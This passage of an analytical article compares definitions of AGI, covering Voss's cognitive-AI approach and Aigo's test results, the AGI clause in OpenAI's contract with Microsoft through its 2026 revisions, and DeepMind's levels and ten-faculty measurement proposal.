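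Voss also argues that errors accumulate when agents carry out many steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete eight steps without a mistake only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. A programmer who makes a typing error sees that the program won't run and fixes it, and a software agent can do the same. Voss's estimate is more accurate when nothing signals the mistake, as when an agent sends a refund to the wrong customer. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on work at a computer's command line, so agents still often fail at long tasks.

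Voss's complaint about efficiency has held up best. A child learns to speak and reason from a few million words, while the largest models train on 10 trillion or more. Children also get years of sight, sound and touch, which his comparison leaves out, but these seem unlikely to make up for a more than millionfold difference. Still, an inefficient learner may eventually be able to do everything a person can. Voss's definition of AGI requires a system to learn in real time, but doesn't limit how much data it may have used beforehand.

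### How Aigo's system is supposed to work

Voss's alternative is a cognitive architecture, a fixed design that combines memory, learning, reasoning and other functions in one system. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes one in which all these functions work on a single store of knowledge.

Aigo's design starts with separate software that turns sights and sounds into lists of measured features. A bouncing ball, for example, might become numbers for how often, how high and how fast it bounces. Each of these numbers has a known meaning. In a language model, the numbers that represent a word come from patterns in the training text, and most of them have no obvious meaning on their own. A concept in Aigo's design can also have as many features as it needs, whereas a language model uses lists of the same length for everything.

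The system then stores these lists in a knowledge graph, a network of items joined by their relationships. For example, the family pet Rover is an item linked to the concept "dog", which is linked to the more abstract category "animal". The system is supposed to form the concept "dog" by generalising from the dogs it has encountered.

The system learns by changing this graph one sentence at a time. Voss told the Data Engineering Podcast that when it reads a sentence, it updates its model immediately and looks for contradictions and gaps. If it has stored Rover as a male dog and someone says that Rover has had puppies, it should detect the contradiction and ask whether Rover is female or the speaker meant that Rover was the father. It should then update the entry permanently with the answer.

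Reasoning uses the same graph, so the system can reason with new facts as soon as it learns them. Short-term memory is the currently active part of the graph. A supervisory layer monitors these processes using what Voss and Jovanović call "cognitive emotions", such as surprise, confusion and boredom. Confusion, for example, could prompt the system to stop and ask its question about Rover.

Older cognitive architectures usually had separate modules for functions such as memory and reasoning, which passed information to each other. Voss and Jovanović think this is too slow and too loosely connected, because every function has to read and update memory constantly. They therefore built their own graph and keep it in the computer's working memory. In their speed test, Aigo's graph did a million lookups in 446 milliseconds, while Neo4j, a widely used graph database, took 747,017 milliseconds, or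 about 12 minutes.

That is a speed-up of almost 1,700 times, but the comparison is between a store inside the program and an external database, which does extra work for every request. The paper doesn't include the experimental details, which readers have to request. Fast lookup removes one obstacle to the design, but it doesn't show that the rest works, including whether the system can form a good concept of a dog.

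A second obstacle is knowledge. Voss used to worry that teaching a machine common sense would take thousands of people many years. He now thinks language models can provide much of it, as long as his system cross-checks their output, such as by querying several models or looking things up in Wikipedia. If someone wanted a poem, his AGI could use ChatGPT to write it. This is sensible engineering, but it means his plan for AGI now depends partly on language models, which he calls a dead end.

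### The 2023 test

Voss and Jovanović published one test of the system against language models, which they ran at the end of August 2023. They gave three systems 419 simple statements in ordinary English and then asked 737 questions about them. Some statements changed earlier ones, such as one saying that Tina wanted only a cat after another had said she wanted a dog and a cat. An answer counted as correct if it was on topic, grammatical and based on the right information.

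| System | What it had to work with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aigo | A few thousand general concepts, such as "person", "animal" and "red" | 88.89% |
| Claude 2 | Its usual training and a 100,000-token context window | 35.33% |
| GPT-4 | Its usual training and an 8,000-token context window | Under 1% |

The GPT-4 result probably reflects the size of its context window more than its intelligence. If the average statement or question took ten tokens (words or parts of words), the material would come to more than 11,000 tokens, not counting the answers, and would not have fit in GPT-4's window. Voss and Jovanović say only that it was "unable to perform the test". Claude 2's window had plenty of room for the material, so its low score is better evidence that the models of that year were bad at tracking many changing facts.

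There are also reasons to be careful with the winning score. The company wrote the questions, judged the answers and tested its own product on the job it already did commercially, which was remembering what customers say. In the same paper, Voss and Jovanović recommend that an outside party develop such benchmarks, to avoid tests that fit what a system can already do. The reported 88.89% also doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 737, since 655 would give 88.87% and 656 would give 89.01%. Claude 2's percentage has the same problem. The scorers may have given partial marks or left some questions out, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

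A more serious limitation is that the system they tested lacked much of the architecture they were arguing for. The paper acknowledges that the current version no longer handled images or sound and had no "low-level, integrated vector support", so it did not work directly with the lists of features central to the theory. The system still relied on hand-written rules, and the paper describes "concept formation" as something to add later. The test therefore shows that a knowledge graph with good language rules could store and update simple facts better than two language models from 2023. It offers almost no evidence for the title's claim that concepts are all you need.

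The test also provides little evidence about current models. As Voss notes, context windows can now hold hundreds of thousands of words, so the whole test would take up a small part of one. Voss would still object that the model doesn't retain the facts after the session ends, but the test didn't measure retention between sessions.

### From call centres back to AGI

Voss has been selling versions of this technology since long before ChatGPT. The research company he founded in 2002 launched its first commercial product in 2009, according to AI Business' *How SmartAction is revolutionising Voice Self Service with IVA* (2015). The product, later called Intelligent Voice Automation, answered telephone calls for companies.

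A biography on CXOTalk's *Peter Voss, Aigo.ai* describes this product as the first "AGI-based" call-centre automation, while Metacast's *Peter Voss, AGI Co-inventor and CEO at Aigo.ai, On Making AI Smarter* (2024) describes it as the first "AI-based" contact centre technology. SmartAction, the company that sells it, uses neither phrase in its main pitch. Its *AI-Powered Virtual Agents* advertises a "conversational AI engine" made specifically for contact centres, with thousands of ready-made components for more than a hundred types of call.

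A system with ready-made parts for a hundred types of call is narrow AI in Voss's own sense, since its engineers worked out beforehand how to handle each type. "AGI-based" can mean at most that some of the technology came from a project whose long-term aim was AGI, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that the telephone service itself had general intelligence. A CogWorld profile of Voss also calls his next product, Aigo, "the second generation of AGI-based 'Conversational AI' technology".

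Voss likes to call Aigo a "chatbot with a brain". Its best-known customer is the American gift company 1-800-Flowers. The chatbot keeps a separate profile for each shopper, so someone who buys chocolates for a niece's birthday might get a suggestion for another present a year later. Voss says that it saved the company thousands of call-centre operators and can keep profiles for 20 million people without mixing their data. He presents this as an advantage over a statistical model that combines everyone's information, although a company can also give a language model separate notes on each customer.

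Voss writes in *The Secret is Out* that around 2019 his company turned from an AGI prototype to commercial work and added many hand-crafted rules about language, logic and business to make its chatbot good enough for call centres. He describes this as stepping into the "Narrow AI Trap", in which pressure for quick results leads engineers to put their own intelligence into a system instead of making it learn. He also says that the commercial version has brought in more than $100 million. That revenue is evidence that customers found the chatbot useful, but because of the hand-crafted rules, it is very little evidence of whether a system built on Voss's theory can learn for itself.

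Late in 2024 the company returned to working only on AGI. It took its latest commercial engine, removed the hand-crafted rules and gave it vision again. In his account of this work, which seems to date from around the end of 2025, Voss says the goal is a system that runs on one ordinary computer and learns by itself any cognitive task that a "smart, educated human remote-worker" could learn, with no more teaching material, help or time than the person would need.

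The team teaches the system roughly as one would teach a child, starting with what a three-year-old knows. About half of its 12 members are "AI psychologists", who write lessons and tests for each stage. According to Voss, the system had reached the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old after less than ten person-years of work, with no spending on cloud computing, and was moving on to the level of a five-year-old. He thought about 50 more people could finish the job in 18 to 24 months, and that the remaining work was engineering, with no fundamental problems left.

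Voss says that the company checks each stage with its own benchmarks and with standard cognitive tests, but he gives no scores. "The level of a four-year-old" could mean many things, since a system might answer the questions in a test for four-year-olds and still be unable to follow a four-year-old's conversation. Voss has argued that ordinary AI benchmarks are unfair to an early-stage AGI because they reward knowledge, which is a fair objection to many of them. ARC-AGI-3 requires very little knowledge and a lot of learning, so a good result on it would be informative even for a system that knows little about the world.

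There is also reason to doubt the schedule. In 2023 Voss and Jovanović said that Aigo and its predecessors had produced AGI prototypes for 20 years, and they set out steps to a "High School" level, a "Graduate" level and then full AGI. Two years later the system was at the level of a small child. In February 2026, FUTO's announcement of a talk by Voss, *Beyond LLMs* (2026), still described it as a "proto-AGI" on its way to human level. None of this proves that the approach is wrong, since Aigo has only 12 people and language models have had far more money. But a forecast of 18 to 24 months deserves some scepticism when the company making it is looking for a partner to pay for 50 more staff. The way to overcome that scepticism would be to let outsiders test whether the system performs at the level of a four-year-old.

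### DARPA's name and Voss's

Voss writes in *Cognitive AI vs Statistical AI* that "DARPA calls Cognitive AI the Third (and final) Wave of AI". Both the name and "final" are wrong. DARPA's 2018 announcement called the third wave "contextual adaptation", and Prabhakar's slides refer to "Three waves of AI technology (so far)".

Voss and Jovanović seem to have added the name "Cognitive AI" to DARPA's scheme when they adapted it in 2023. They list the third wave as "Cognitive AI, autonomous contextual adaptation", putting their own term before DARPA's, and cite DARPA for the whole list. Others then repeated the attribution as fact. Programming Insider, for example, says that DARPA "has classified" Voss's approach as the third wave.

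Cognitive AI overlaps with DARPA's third wave, since Voss wants the same abilities that DARPA hoped for. Aigo could fairly be described as trying to build a third-wave system in DARPA's sense, much as Intel spoke of reaching "capabilities outlined in DARPA's perspective". But a list of desired abilities doesn't imply a particular way of achieving them. DARPA's neuro-symbolic programme combined the first two waves, whereas Voss and Jovanović insist that cognitive AI is "not just a mashup" of them. Aigo does, however, now call its design an Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture.

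They also classify other systems in their own way, putting Watson in the first wave with the chess computer Deep Blue, as an example of largely hand-crafted AI. This understates Watson's use of machine learning. It also means that Voss doesn't count Watson, IBM's flagship cognitive computing system, as cognitive AI.

### A goal or a route

Voss's statements show that cognitive AI has the same goal as AGI, although he sometimes contrasts it so sharply with the AI everyone else is building that it sounds like a different one. He and Jovanović call it the "most definitive and direct path to AGI", and elsewhere he says that its defining characteristics are the ones needed for AGI. On the Data Engineering Podcast he used "AGI or cognitive AI" as two names for the same thing. OpenAI and Aigo both want a machine that can do people's cognitive work, but they disagree about how to build it.

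However, Voss builds part of his method into his definition of AGI. He requires an AGI to learn incrementally and in real time, and he counts a system as learning only if its core model changes. Under this definition, as he interprets it, a language model that kept excellent notes and could take over any office job in a week might still not be AGI, although an employer would probably see no difference between it and a machine that updates its core model. His claim that language models cannot reach AGI would then be true whatever they could do at work, and it would no longer be a useful prediction. His target for Aigo, learning any remote worker's job with no more help than a person gets, avoids this problem because it concerns only what the system can do, so a language model could meet it too.

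The four users' criteria compare as follows.

| User | What "cognitive" names | Criteria | Relation to AGI | Could a system fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | A line of products | Learns at scale, reasons with purpose, interacts naturally | A separate and more modest aim | Hardly, since IBM set no thresholds |
| Intel Labs | A research programme | World model, theory of mind, continual learning, late-binding context | Aims at human-level cognitive abilities | Partly; continual learning is testable, but Singer gave no test for an explicit model of the world or of other minds |
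| iFlytek | A stage of AI, and a language model sold under that name | Understands and reasons, beyond calculating and perceiving | Not part of the criteria | Hardly, since the stage has no fixed threshold |
| Aigo | A technical approach | Learns in real time, forms concepts, monitors its own thinking | A route to AGI | Yes, if outsiders test whether it can learn a remote worker's job as a person would |

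## OpenAI's definition of AGI and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its April 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A year later, OpenAI signed a contract with Microsoft that used almost the same words to limit which technology Microsoft could license. For the next several years, a lot of money depended on whether AGI had arrived, and the two companies mostly had opposite interests in the answer.

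### What the charter wording leaves open

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what systems can do, so a system can clearly fail to meet the definition, as every system did in 2018. The definition becomes much harder to apply as systems improve.

"Economically valuable work" presumably means paid work, though parents and volunteers do valuable work unpaid. The phrase includes physical work. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as performing "most economically-valuable cognitive tasks as well or better than a human", which is a much easier target, because "cognitive" excludes plumbing and most of nursing, and "as well" means that a machine only has to match a human.

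"Most" could refer to the number of jobs or to their value. Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners, carers and cooks who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms only the office workers, but all of them, covers 40% of the jobs and 69% of the pay, so it is AGI only if "most" refers to value.

The total also changes over time. Once machines do a job cheaply, employers stop paying people much to do it, so the job may no longer add much to the total. A system gets closer to AGI with every job it takes over if it is judged against the jobs of 2018, but it may never get there if it is judged against the jobs people still hold, because machines are bad at those.

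"Humans" could mean typical workers in each job or the best ones, and "outperform" could mean better, faster or cheaper. The charter doesn't specify how long a "highly autonomous" system must work without help or who measures its performance.

OpenAI's founders didn't treat the wording as exact. In their 2019 post *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". The company's web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Such differences matter much more in a contract than in a mission statement.

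### The 2019 licence

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". In the announcement, he also described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". This is a far higher standard than the charter's, since most paid work doesn't require world-class expertise.

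The contract's definition of AGI became public only in 2026, when the 36-page agreement became an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", so a hundred specialised programs might meet its definition together, but the contract's "a system" suggests that one system must meet the definition alone.

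OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its later technology or sell it to someone else, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration. Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have been "null and void". In *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Ticong (2025) says that Microsoft could have kept existing models and risked losing only later ones. GeekWire, whose reporters reviewed more than 200 court documents, also describes a loss of future models, so Ticong's narrower account is probably right.

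Microsoft had other reasons to sign. Amy Hood, its finance chief, wrote in an internal email that the real money would come from selling OpenAI cloud computing. The exclusion of AGI fitted OpenAI's nonprofit mission because it kept the most powerful technology out of any investor's hands. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2018 term sheet that advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

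### The reported $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 The Information reported a very different definition, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The companies had not announced this definition themselves.

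This definition makes sense as protection for an investor, though it is an odd way to define intelligence. OpenAI had capped its early investors' returns, and under this definition Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay those returns in full. OpenAI would still gain from declaring AGI early, but it would find the declaration much harder to justify. The Decoder noted that the company was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. OpenAI could still argue that a system had "the ability" to generate the required profits before it had generated them.

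It is unclear whether the profit test replaced the charter definition. The Information's wording, "only when", suggests that it did. But OpenAI said on a 2023 web page about its structure that its board would decide when it had attained AGI, as the charter defines it, and that Microsoft's licence did not cover such a system. Ticong describes a board declaration and a profit threshold as separate ways for Microsoft to lose access. The contract may have contained both tests, perhaps with different consequences.

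The two definitions can give opposite answers. Suppose a university builds a system that outperforms people at 70% of paid work, however one counts it, and lets everyone run it for free. The system is AGI under the charter, but it earns the university almost nothing. It could arguably earn $100 billion if the university started charging, but if rivals offered equally good systems, competition would keep prices and profits low without making the system any less capable.

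A system that only chose which advertisement to show each person would pass the profit test if it earned its owner $100 billion in profit, but it would clearly fail the charter's test. Workers around the world earn very roughly $50 trillion a year, so $100 billion is about 0.2% of one year's pay. The profit test measures how much money the owner keeps, which depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what the system can do.

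### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was already AGI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in a California court in early 2024. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that he alleged GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already AGI. He asked the court to declare GPT-4 to be AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

In this case Musk, an outsider to the contract, wanted AGI declared early. If he had won, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the best model it had, and his own AI company, xAI, would have benefited. OpenAI, which might one day want to declare AGI over Microsoft's objections, had to argue that AGI hadn't arrived.

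OpenAI had the better argument. GPT-4 failed both halves of the charter definition, because it could not do most jobs and needed a person to direct it at nearly every step. Musk's lawyers cited its exam results and a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers called it an early and incomplete version of AGI. In court papers quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". A Boston College law professor told reporters that if Musk was treating a single 2015 email as the founding contract, the claim would "fall well short". The technology writer M.G. Siegler said it seemed "wild" that a trial would in effect ask a jury to define AGI.

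Musk dropped the suit in June 2024, before the judge could rule on it, and brought a new one in federal court that August. By the time the second case reached trial in April 2026, it was mainly about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The Verge lists claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) puts the damages Musk wanted at $79 billion or more. None of these claims required a jury to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI.

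### Five levels and Altman's doubts

OpenAI also used an internal five-level scale that didn't require anyone to say whether AGI had arrived. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that executives had shown it to staff. Chatbots, at the first level, can hold a conversation. "Reasoners", at the second, solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. "Agents", at the third, can spend days carrying out tasks for a user, and "innovators", at the fourth, help to invent things. A system at the fifth level can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first level and close to the second.

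The scale has no level called AGI. A system might outperform people at most paid work well before it could run an organisation, so AGI as the charter defines it could arrive below the fifth level. The abilities have not arrived strictly in order. Current models help with original mathematics, which seems to belong to the fourth level, but still often fail at long computer tasks, which belong to the third.

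In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term". One reason he gave CNBC was that people define it in several ways, and that a definition based on the world's work is difficult to apply because the work keeps changing. The point about work is a fair criticism of OpenAI's own charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That same month, Altman told reporters that AGI would come when AIs could learn continuously.

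Later that year Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder quotes them as saying they would "define what that means" rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". This goal should be easier to check than "most economically valuable work" because it names a single job and a date, as long as OpenAI defines the researcher before it thinks it has built one.

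### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI could not easily drop the term "AGI" because its contract with Microsoft still depended on it. According to Fortune, Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. Microsoft had a good opportunity to address this in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and, GeekWire's documents show, needed Microsoft's approval. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it didn't complete the change by the end of the year.

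The companies signed new terms on 28 October. According to OpenAI's summary (2025), if the company declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it. OpenAI still had to declare AGI first, so it could also choose to wait. Some accounts, including GeekWire's, instead describe the panel as making the declaration itself.

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Three other things still depended on the panel:

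- Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI therefore still gained from an early declaration of AGI, but Microsoft had much less to lose and now had a small reason to want one. The new terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, it had to keep the computing power used for its models below a set limit. OpenAI said this limit was well above what developers used for leading models at the time, so it probably had little effect yet.

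The new process still lacked a public standard. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* observed that the companies had named neither the panel's members nor its criteria, and that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, did not share a definition. Earlier that year, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Nadella had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was world economic growth of 10%. Nadella may well have believed in that standard, but growth that fast would be extraordinary, so the standard would also have kept OpenAI paying Microsoft for a long time.

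### February 2026: the definition stands

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that their October terms still applied, and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The statement didn't include the definition, so readers could not tell whether it was the charter's, the profit threshold or some combination.

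The statement helped Microsoft because it confirmed that OpenAI would also share revenue from its deals with other cloud companies. Amazon's investment may have given OpenAI a second reason to declare AGI early. The Daily Star cites a report by The Information that the investment could depend on whether OpenAI listed on the stock market or achieved AGI. If so, declaring AGI might have released money from Amazon and, once the panel agreed, ended the payments to Microsoft.

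### April 2026: fixed dates instead of AGI

Two months later the companies changed the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would continue to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but only up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

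The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, adding "as far as I can tell", and The Verge came to the same conclusion. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, states as fact that the clause is no longer in effect.

They are right about the payments and Microsoft's licence to the models, which both now have fixed end dates. Microsoft's exclusivity, which was to last until AGI, has also ended. The inference is weaker for OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to them could end early if the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement doesn't mention them. This could still be the panel's one remaining role, unless the full amendment removed it.

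Under the published terms, the timing of an AGI declaration no longer affects either company's revenue-share payments. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early, and Microsoft gave up exclusivity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the end of Microsoft's own payments as what Microsoft got in return. Alex Heath wrote in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* that access to more computing power was "clearly worth more than whatever AGI meant" to OpenAI. Fixed terms are also easier to explain to investors, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, as Wheatley reported in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026).

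Brockman's statement in September 2026 that AGI had arrived therefore had little effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. But the charter's definition still matters for a promise in the same document. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI has committed to stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, but names no panel to decide when a rival has come that close.

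## Two attempts to measure AGI against human abilities

OpenAI's charter compares machines with workers, but paid work proved hard to measure. Two research groups have instead compared machines with human mental abilities. Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023 and a list of ten mental faculties in March 2026. In October 2025, a group led by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published a scoring system in which 100% means AGI.

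### DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and decided against a single threshold. They rated systems by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well).

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
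|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
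| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, to be rated at that level. In September 2023 the researchers thought ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple programming but only at the emerging level on most other tasks, so they called it an "Emerging AGI".

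The grid helps in comparing other definitions of AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with language models, and his definition corresponds to the first level. Legg's definition, a machine that can do what people can typically do, roughly matches the second. Morris and colleagues put the definition in OpenAI's charter at the fourth, which is a strict reading of "outperform humans". On that reading, a machine at the third level would be AGI by Legg's definition but not by OpenAI's.

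Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. People may have good reasons to give a capable system little freedom. A learner driver, for example, needs a car that doesn't drive itself. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a very capable system that only answered questions would not qualify, though it could on DeepMind's grid.

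The second level, "competent", is harder to reach than its name suggests because it compares a system with "skilled adults". Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. By the same rule, they would compare its Japanese translation with that of people who know Japanese, and its tax advice with that of people who know tax law. A machine at the median of every such group would have a wider range of skills than any one person. Legg's "what people can typically do" is a lower standard, although Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, treated the two as a match.

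Morris and colleagues also proposed no benchmark for the grid and declined to say what share of tasks counts as "most", beyond guessing that it would be very high and probably below 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the grid makes generality all or nothing. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that no agreed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so both remain largely up to DeepMind.

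### Ten faculties and a human sample

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, tried to supply the missing test in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They divided human cognition into eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which use several basic faculties together. The table illustrates the faculties with an assistant who has to organise a surprise retirement dinner.

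| Faculty | What it covers | At the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sights, sounds and text | Reading the menu |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions | Writing the invitations |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Spotting the one relevant email among fifty |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Working out an unfamiliar booking system |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Remembering a guest's allergy |
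| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Ruling out a restaurant that closes on Mondays |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Noticing doubt about the date and checking it |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back, switching between tasks | Waiting for the booking before inviting anyone |
| Problem solving (composite) | Overcoming obstacles | Finding another place when the restaurant cancels |
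| Social cognition (composite) | Reading people and responding suitably | Keeping the secret from the guest of honour |

Burnell and colleagues break each faculty down further. Memory includes forgetting, since a useful memory has to drop outdated facts. Social cognition includes negotiation, but also deception and persuasion, which they note could be harmful. Some abilities have no exact human counterpart, such as a language model's ability to receive text directly rather than through eyes or fingers. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

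The taxonomy classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. A language model and Voss's knowledge graph would be assessed with the same tests, without credit or penalty for their designs.

Testing has three stages. In the first, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, so that a system can't do well just by being good at multiple choice. They should be kept private, because a model trained on the answers may only be repeating them. An outside party should check the tasks and the results.

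The evaluators then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This specifies which humans "human level" refers to, which most definitions of AGI leave open.

In the last stage, the evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. They report the ten percentiles as a profile and do not combine them into one score. Current systems are so uneven that one score would hide what a user most needs to know. Two systems with the same average might fail at different jobs because one can't plan and the other can't remember. The researchers think a system that falls behind people on even one faculty clearly does not match the generality of human intelligence.

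They describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations. Few people would meet that condition. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten (½ to the tenth power). But such abilities tend to go together. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. So a machine only slightly better than average at everything would be a better all-rounder than most people.

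A profile still requires averaging. Results for remembering facts, events and planned errands have to be combined into one memory score, and someone must decide how much each counts. Burnell and colleagues mention simply combining the task results, or using a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question. They also want evaluators to report the uncertainty of each score, partly because the same system can do a task well once and badly the next time.

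Their paper profiles three hypothetical systems but no real one, mainly because good tests were scarce, especially for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition.

### The $200,000 contest

DeepMind tried to fill this gap with a public contest on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited people to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions. Entrants could submit their tests from 17 March to 16 April. The two best entries for each faculty would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each, with results due on 1 June.

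*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026) describes one entry, the Optimizer Benchmark, which tests executive functions. Lothian explains the contest's premise that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a model may score well by solving new problems or by recognising old ones.

The month-long contest was a cheap way to get benchmarks, which are material for the first of the three stages. The announcement asked entrants to try their tests on leading models but did not mention trying them on people. Collecting a human sample is slow and expensive, and that work comes after the contest. Without a sample, nobody can say whether a model that scores 70% on a test of attention did better or worse than a typical adult. DeepMind would also have to keep an entry's questions private or write new ones before using it in the protocol.

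### Legg's bar and Hassabis's bar

DeepMind's leaders do not use a single standard. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times interview with Legg, the company defines AGI as AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. That could mean what a typical brain does or anything any brain has ever done.

Legg calls the first meaning "minimal AGI" and the second "full AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*.

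The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks matching typical people is too easy a target. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he quotes a post in which Legg defined AGI as "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Marcus calls this a redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from what he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier. Legg may have been stricter in that discussion, but Morris and colleagues cite his 2008 work for almost the same definition as the one in his post.

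Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, uses the second meaning. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system is trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he also asked whether a system could invent the game of Go, rather than just play it well.

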